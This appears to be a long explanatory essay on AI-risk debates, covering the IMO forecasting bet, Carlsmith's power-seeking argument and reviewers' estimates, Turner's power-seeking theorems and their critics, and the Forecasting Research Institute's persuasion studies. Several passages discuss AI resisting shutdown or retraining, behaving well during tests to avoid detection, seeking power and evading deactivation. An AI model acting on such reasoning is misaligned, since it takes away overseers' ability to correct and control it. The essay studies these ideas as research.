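*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the medal revealed little about what AI could do. Evan Chen, an American coach who rates Olympiad problems on a difficulty scale, put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 in another competition and one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. So five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the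 sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Five problems had been this easy only once before since 2000.

Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because the models produced five complete proofs with no logical gaps when they could submit only one answer to each problem. Mowshowitz was more impressed, less by the medal than by the fact that general-purpose language models had won it, since methods that work on long proofs might work on other tasks that are hard to check. These views are compatible, because the way the models solved the problems could be important even though the problems were a poor test of whether AI had become better at mathematics.

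Christiano had foreseen part of this. He had worried that a conventional theorem-proving program might win gold in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The one unsolved problem in 2025 was of that kind. But the winners were language models, and he had expected other kinds of program to be the main threat to his forecast.

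### Why the bet says little about takeoff

On Christiano's own figures, the result should have raised his probability of a hard takeoff by 20 percentage points. By Bayes' rule, he must have given AI about a 13% chance of winning gold if a hard takeoff was coming and about a 6% chance if it wasn't. An observer who doesn't share that judgment has no reason to make the same update.

The bet gave everyone else little evidence about the main disagreement. Christiano's case for smooth progress concerned crowded and profitable fields, and he pointed out in advance that theorem proving was neither. It also had no established trend for a sudden success to break. He thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods, and an AI could win gold whether or not there was a four-year doubling.

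The numbers were also too close together to distinguish the two worldviews. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and Yudkowsky had quickly reached his 16% by doubling somebody else's figure. One reader of Christiano's post wrote down 30% and, when asked why, offered little more than intuition. By the same arithmetic, he gains almost four times as much credit as Christiano and almost twice as much as Yudkowsky, but nobody would conclude that he understands takeoff better than they do. It would take ten independent results as strong as this one to move from trusting the two men equally to favoring one by 1,000 to 1, and they had struggled to find even one question to bet on.

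Christiano has also played down the significance of his own mistake. In his comment on the market, he noted that he had doubled his estimate within a week in 2021 after looking at old problems, without seeing any progress in AI. He called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He thought this bias had also helped lower his final estimate but wasn't the main factor, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

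The date of the result also matters, and a yes-or-no question doesn't capture it. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, another online discussion of the contest, a commenter who appears to be Christiano wrote that a gold medal as early as 2023 would have made him expect transformative AI well before 2030. Mowshowitz observed that by the time the gold medal came in 2025, many people had already gone far beyond the 40% by 2040 that Christiano had promised to adopt. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky appears to have published a full account of how the result changed his view of takeoff.

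Even a much greater mathematical achievement would be little evidence for either Yudkowsky's or Ngo's view, because both allowed for one. In September 2021 Ngo wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, and at much else, while still falling well short of general intelligence. He supposed that Yudkowsky disagreed, but Yudkowsky answered that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, before the world ended. He made an exception for an AI that could design advanced nanomachines. An AI doing so safely would be good evidence for Ngo's view, but Yudkowsky's theory implies that trying it could kill everyone.

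## The argument that advanced AI would seek power, broken into premises and into theorems

Yudkowsky and Ngo kept returning to whether an AI that plans well enough to be useful would also try to gain power. Researchers who think so usually appeal to instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. The argument starts from the premise that survival and resources help with almost any goal. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing advanced AI, gives the example of an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi. It could calculate more digits with more computers and none if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate threats, even if it isn't hostile to people.

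*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims of very different strength that this informal version runs together. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone can therefore accept the whole example about the digits of pi and still doubt that advanced AI would permanently disempower humanity.

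In 2021, researchers made two attempts to state the argument precisely enough to settle it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke it into premises so that readers could say which one they rejected. Alexander Turner and four colleagues turned part of it into a theorem, with a proof that readers could check line by line.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

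| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
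| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The alignment premise depends on the fact that developers can't write down everything they value, so they reward something easier to measure. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick. The program stood the red brick on its end. Tests can catch mistakes like this, but a system that understands its situation may behave well during tests so that people will use it. Carlsmith still gave the premise a probability of only 40%. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might work quite well, and that successful deception would require a fairly specific pattern of incentives.

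The probability drops from 14% to 5.4% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the end of human control. Governments might act in time, especially in a slower takeoff. But Carlsmith was also pessimistic about their response, because an AI failure on that scale would mean that earlier warnings had not been enough.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He had never treated the 5% as precise. His low and high estimates for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that he mostly discussed the subject with his friends and colleagues, who were unusually worried about AI. He published numbers mainly to make disagreement more productive.

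### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve let it publish their comments. Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace are philosophers. Most of the others worked on AI forecasting, safety or governance. All figures are percentages.

| Reviewer | Timing | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
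|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
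| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | <1 | <0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of almost 4 million. Much of this gap comes from Thorstad, who gave the alignment premise a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the disempowerment premise 1 in 200. Among the ten reviewers other than Thorstad and the computer scientist, no single premise accounts for most of the spread. On a logarithmic scale, where the premises' contributions add up, timing and alignment each account for about 25% of it, disempowerment for 22%, damage for 15%, catastrophe for 9% and incentives for 4%.

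Lifland's total, for example, is about 58 times Aschenbrenner's. He gives the disempowerment premise 4 times the probability that Aschenbrenner does, the timing premise 2.6 times, and the alignment and catastrophe premises 1.9 times each, with smaller differences on the rest. If they agreed about disempowerment, their largest disagreement, their totals would still be 14 times apart. So several moderate disagreements can combine into what looks like a clash of worldviews, and resolving one of them can still leave a large gap between the totals.

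Separating the premises also shows that Wallace's estimate of 2% is lower than Carlsmith's 5% only because Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. If they do arrive, Wallace's other figures imply a risk of about 17% and Carlsmith's about 8%. A reader who has become convinced since 2021 that such systems are coming would therefore consider Wallace the less sceptical of the two.

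In a written exchange with Carlsmith, Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that a misaligned AI would be one dangerous agent among many. He wrote that competition already keeps Amazon and China in check, and that people could use other AI systems against a rogue one or send the US Navy to stop its supply of chips. Carlsmith answered that rivals can restrain one another and still push everyone else aside. No single human rules the world, for example, but chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans as a whole. Similarly, AI systems could compete with one another to maximise clicks on different websites while people could no longer compete with any of them.

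Carlsmith concluded that much of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner was about whether people and the tools they control would remain competitive with misaligned systems. Aschenbrenner said his estimate could change substantially if he learned that many AI systems would deceive people in a similar way over a long period, or that an AI could make the sudden leap that Hanson and Yudkowsky called "foom". Neither had won the argument, but they had found cruxes that somebody could investigate.

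Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance who answered the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He distrusted talk of an AI's "objectives" and expected that networks of specialised systems might do much of the advanced work, as thousands of people and many programs did in developing the International Space Station. Carlsmith agreed that anyone who predicted Google's behaviour by treating it as a very large human would often go wrong. Garfinkel was also unsure what counted as permanent disempowerment, and asked about the world of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer copies of human minds take over. Carlsmith replied that it depended on whether the copies were human and how deliberately people had chosen that outcome. The two therefore still disagreed over definitions, although the argument had been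 split into six carefully worded premises.

Garfinkel did change his mind about some things, especially why people might use systems they know to be misaligned. Later, 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, also reviewed the report. Their median estimate was 1%, and Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he had not moved his own estimate far towards theirs.

### Does multiplying premises bias the answer?

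Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by splitting it into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspects Carlsmith of doing this. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, so six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's example of the mistake is an analysis in which the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages.

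The arithmetic is sound, because each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises. But people may not raise the later probabilities enough. Suppose a plan has six steps, each with a 90% chance of success if the planners are competent and a 10% chance if they are incompetent, and we think the two are equally likely. The first step has a 50% chance. Each success makes it more likely that the planners are competent, so the chance rises to 82% for the second step, 89% for the third and about 90% for the rest. The whole plan has a 27% chance, but someone who gave every step 50% would get 1.6%.

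Soares thinks something similar applies to AI. If the future matches the first few premises, whoever wrote them probably understands what is going on, so the later premises deserve more confidence. He also objects that Carlsmith requires several things to go wrong for a catastrophe but only one to go right for survival. To show the opposite framing, Soares supposes that people will survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival.

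Carlsmith replies that some claims really do require many things to happen, and that their probabilities should then be multiplied. One example is the prediction that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Stating a claim as a single premise can also hide how many things it requires. He thinks an argument should be divided in the right places, and that anything linking several premises, such as the planners' competence in the example above, should be a separate premise. People might survive even if some of the three items on Soares's list are missing, so anyone who uses the list must also estimate how likely it is that all three are necessary.

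Carlsmith and Soares also each estimated the argument's probability with both three premises and six. Carlsmith gave the three premises in his shorter version 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, the same as his result for six. Soares gave the same three 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then chose quick figures for the original six, which gave 69%. The extra premises lowered Soares's answer by 8 percentage points, which supports his objection, but he and Carlsmith were still at least 64 points apart with either version. So the number of premises explains little of their disagreement. Carlsmith's figures may still have been too low in both versions, since he had become used to thinking in terms of the six.

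Soares did have some effect on Carlsmith, who wrote that he was considering a higher probability of disempowerment because a world that suffers $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI may already be close to losing control. Soares had also asked why governments that couldn't ban risky virus research after Covid-19 would stop a far more profitable technology after a warning, and Carlsmith found this comparison fairly compelling. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%, which moved it closer to Soares's view, though nothing shows that Soares caused the increase.

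### A theorem about keeping options open

A small example shows the main idea of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a paper by Turner and his colleagues. An AI can shut down, or it can enter a hallway that leads to room B and room C. It stays for good wherever it ends up, and its reward depends only on where that is. We don't know what the rewards are, so we list every way of assigning 3, 2 and 1 to shutdown, room B and room C.

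| Off | Room B | Room C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases simply because it can lead to two outcomes, while shutting down leads to one. With 99 rooms instead of two, shutting down would be best in only 1% of cases.

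The proof works by swapping rewards. In the first row, the AI prefers to shut down. Exchanging the rewards for "off" and room B gives the third row, in which it prefers to stay on. The same exchange turns the second row into the fifth. Every case that favours shutting down therefore has a matching case that favours staying on, so at least as many cases favour staying on as shutting down.

The paper defines power as how well an agent can expect to do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. The AI's average reward for being off is 2. In the hallway it can pick the better room, so its average reward is 16/6, or about 2.7, and the hallway therefore gives it more power.

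The general theorems, as Thorstad sets them out, cover any finite set of states and any degree of patience. One position offers at least as many options as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, with the states renamed. Being in room B forever, for instance, is a copy of being off forever. A position that contains such a copy has at least as much power for most goals. Moving towards it also tends to be the best choice, provided the agent can't reach the same places by another move.

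Turner and his colleagues inferred that agents that act optimally would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. Their theorems don't prove that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, so they labelled that claim a conjecture. *Institutional AI* cites their work to help explain why capable systems develop goals such as self-preservation, but the theorems are about agents that act optimally and don't describe how any system develops.

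### What the counting leaves out

In the theorems, "most" means most of the versions of a belief that we get by swapping labels, not "probably". Suppose developers have good evidence that their AI will want to shut down when asked, and they are 95% confident of it. Swapping the labels in that belief gives one version in which they are 95% sure that the AI prefers room B and another in which they are 95% sure that it prefers room C. Two of the three versions favour staying on, as the theorems require, but the developers can still be right about the AI they built.

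Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. He wants to help her. If we shuffled his values among the four outcomes, three-quarters of the arrangements would make him prefer a crime. But we wouldn't infer that he was lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing and experience didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't choose an AI's values at random either, and Turner's model does not include training.

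This is a strong objection to using the theorems as a forecast. It gives less support to optimism, because training that isn't random could still favour the wrong values. To justify optimism, Thorstad would have to show that training produces good values about as reliably as a decent upbringing does.

Another of Thorstad's objections shows how much the theorems' results depend on how we count states. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with a "Dreamland" of many connected states, in which the AI counts sheep and can never leave. In the small example, with three dream states and two rooms, Dreamland would be the best choice for 60% of the possible rankings. If the theorems predict what real AIs will do, developers can make an AI harmless by adding enough dream states. Turner's defenders could reply that an AI with plans for the outside world would see all the dream states as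 much the same. That is surely right, but it relies on knowing something about the AI's goals, which the counting was supposed to do without.

The "power" in the theorems is also much milder than the power that worries people. An agent that wants to save whales has more power in Turner's sense when it has more ways of saving them. Following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer people to deal with. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, set out five challenges and applied them to both Turner's model and an older one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

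### Agreement on the conditional

The mathematics produced some agreement on a conditional claim, that certain ideal agents tend to seek power, but it did not narrow the dispute entirely to whether real systems resemble those agents. Thorstad accepts Turner's proof and disputes what follows from it. Two other philosophers examined the convergence thesis using decision theory and found it partly right. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep options open.

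Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that advanced AI would seek power, but concludes that the claim may predict little. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of two options gives it more power. A laboratory is more useful than a television station to an agent that wants to cure a disease, and less useful to one that wants to win an election. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which makes sense because an agent that controls both the laboratory and the television station doesn't have to choose between them.

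The agreement does not extend to every goal on the usual list. Gallow's agents tend to preserve their desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals only while it has them. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational for leaving medical school. But an AI that learns today that its developers will retrain it tomorrow still has its old goal today, so it may have a reason to resist. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step. It argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account it examines supports the conclusion that advanced AI would be dangerous.

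Researchers therefore share a fairly modest claim, that if an agent is ideal and we know nothing about its goals, it will usually do at least as well by keeping its options open. They still disagree about whether real systems are like such agents, and whether keeping options open has much to do with taking over the world. Better data on AI systems could help with the first disagreement. No experiment on an AI will settle the second, because it is about whether the theorem's definition of power captures the original worry.

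Tarsney's exception depends on whether an AI would have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which in turn depends on how fast takeoff is and how many rivals the AI has. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these questions in 2008, and Aschenbrenner identified them as a crux. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that high-level arguments for AI risk, including his own report to some extent, rarely examine the trade-offs that an AI with limited power would face. For example, an AI that would like to rule the world has a good reason not to try if it expects to fail and be shut down.

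The dispute over training is not much closer to being resolved. When Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's draft, he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. By 2026 he had examined one in detail and was still unconvinced. As evidence that language models understand morality, he cited GPT-4o's response to an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told the model to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

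This is decent evidence against the old fear that an AI would misread its instructions because it didn't know what people care about. But Carlsmith's alignment premise is about what a system will do, and a system can know the right answer to a moral question without acting on it. Better evidence comes from how AI systems behave when they have real tasks and opportunities, though researchers disagree about how to interpret that too.

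## The Forecasting Research Institute's tests of persuasion, 2022 to 2026

The debates described so far left few records of what people believed before and after arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has collected such records since 2022. Its researchers organised long arguments between people who disagreed about AI and asked them for their probabilities before and after. They have since begun to compare the shorter-range forecasts with what happened.

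### Four months of argument in 2022

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. The organisers gave them incentives both to forecast accurately and to persuade others.

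The experts rated every potential extinction threat as more dangerous than the superforecasters did, and the gap was widest for AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives these medians, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
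| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future of AI. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small difference compared with the eightfold one between their estimates of extinction risk.

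Some participants and readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within the teams dwindled over the months. Peter McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to defend his own view, because he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent AI was hype. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were hearing the arguments about extinction for the first time, while also dealing with a dozen other questions. If these critics were right, a longer and more focused conversation between better-chosen people should have produced more agreement.

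### Eight weeks in 2023

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree run together to find out why they disagree or to test who is right. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The other 11 participants, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned the reviews of Carlsmith's report, funded the study and recommended many of the concerned group.

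The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

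Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled billions of prosperous people would not count.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
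|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, and the ratio between their odds fell from 333 to 208, but little of this change came from argument. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously; OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the study began. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

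It isn't clear that the sceptics moved towards the concerned group. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and a tenth raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, but their mean estimate fell.

The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%. The study's original subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) changed "potential and pitfalls" to "limits" when they published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

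The institute's researchers considered four explanations for the lasting gap: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different events by 2030, they expected different events later, or they disagreed about something deeper than AI.

### Did the two groups understand each other?

In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, that theory deserves little weight without real examples, and that 2100 is too soon. The concerned group summarised the sceptics' arguments in nearly the same way. The sceptics also correctly summarised the concerned group's arguments that alignment is an unsolved problem, that past trends are a poor guide to something unprecedented, and that competition may make developers careless.

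A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. This claim, which Soares also pressed on Carlsmith, determines which outcome a person treats as normal and which as needing a long explanation. The sceptics seem to have understood the concerned group's individual arguments better than the assumption behind them.

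Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can state an argument accurately without appreciating why others find it persuasive, and the concerned group spent much less time on the project than the sceptics did. Field found that many AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, but these sceptics had read about it, discussed it for weeks and could explain it. Their median forecast still moved by just 0.02 percentage points, which counts against ignorance as the explanation for scepticism.

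### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, some event before then ought to bring their views closer. Participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe that each person must expect if the event didn't happen.

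They scored the questions in two ways. "Value of information" is how much a person expects an answer to reduce her own uncertainty about catastrophe. A standard measure of uncertainty, called entropy, is 1 for a credence of 50% and 0 for complete certainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose Alice thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely, which gives an uncertainty of 0.722. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it can, she will raise her credence in the catastrophe to 28%, with an uncertainty of 0.855. If it can't, she will lower it to 15.7%, with an uncertainty of 0.627. The average of these two uncertainties, weighted by their chances, is 0.707. That is 2% less than she started with, so the question scores 2%. A question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%.

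Alice's 2% is typical of the concerned group's best questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues instead picked the best question for each participant, the median score was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

"Value of discrimination" measures how much the answer to a question should change the disagreement between two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The highest-scoring question was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The following example shows the calculation for the middle pair, using the study's names for them.

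| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, as of 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To get a single probability that METR finds these abilities, the method multiplies Blake's and Yael's odds and takes the square root, which corresponds to 22.2%. The expected gap is then 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic scale the study used to measure disagreement.

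Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is right. With Yael's figure of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because under Bayes' rule she can't expect her credence to fall on average, and Blake's hardly changes whatever METR finds. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. So Yael should expect the question to bring them no closer, while Blake should expect it to close 8% of the gap, mostly because Yael will be reassured if METR finds nothing.

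### Why one question closes so little

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently give herself more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%. If some event would raise her estimate to 20%, she must now give that event at most a 0.5% chance. She must therefore be almost sure that any event that would make her worried won't happen, so such an event adds very little to the expected convergence.

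Some large gaps can still be easy to close. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40% but agree about what would cause it. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI produces explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They differ because one gives that growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

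The real participants also disagreed about what events would mean. If METR did find the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would go to 1% and the median concerned participant's would be 25%. The disagreement was even clearer over economic growth. The concerned group's median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no connection. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

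Of the questions that will have answers by 2030, the one with the highest value of information for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. Even so, participants trusted people who reasoned like them to recognise good evidence, but didn't trust the other side to do so. Elga would predict this for two groups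 that don't regard each other as peers.

Neither group's median participant would change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before deployment, though both are popular topics. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' estimate unchanged. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance.

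The exact scores are less reliable than these patterns. One question was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, with individual answers in the longer exercise ranging from 6% to 90%. Participants also misjudged what would change their estimates. The concerned group had expected new policies to make little difference, but several of them changed their estimates during the study because policymakers were paying attention. Nobody forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together, so the small reductions can't simply be added up.

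The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. In 2026 AI models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, which is the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. But the break-ins do not settle the question, which also covers replication and evading deactivation. The question's wording leaves room for argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong pointed out that one criterion is much harder than the others for a model that runs on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

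The same break-ins bear on another of the study's questions, which asks whether developers will disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power. The behaviours that count as seeking power include hacking on the system's own initiative. A worried reader could say that the 2026 models did this, and a sceptic could reply that they were carrying out a hacking test that people had given them. The study anticipated this problem. Someone who expects danger imagines an alarming "yes", while a sceptic imagines one that only just satisfies the wording.

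### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were closer when they covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or make people so miserable that their average rating of their lives fell below 4 out of 10.

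| When it happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the sceptics' figures for the three periods don't add up to 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which introduces an interview with Karger, features this long-run concern among sceptics as its idea of the week.

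Part of the dispute is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said "never". The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

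But the agreement is weaker than the 30% and 40% figures suggest. The researchers reached it by broadening the question to include milder disasters and nine more centuries, and the groups still disagreed widely about extinction this century. The median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by then was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. Timing also matters, because a government that expects a disaster in 2045 has to act sooner than one that expects it in 2450.

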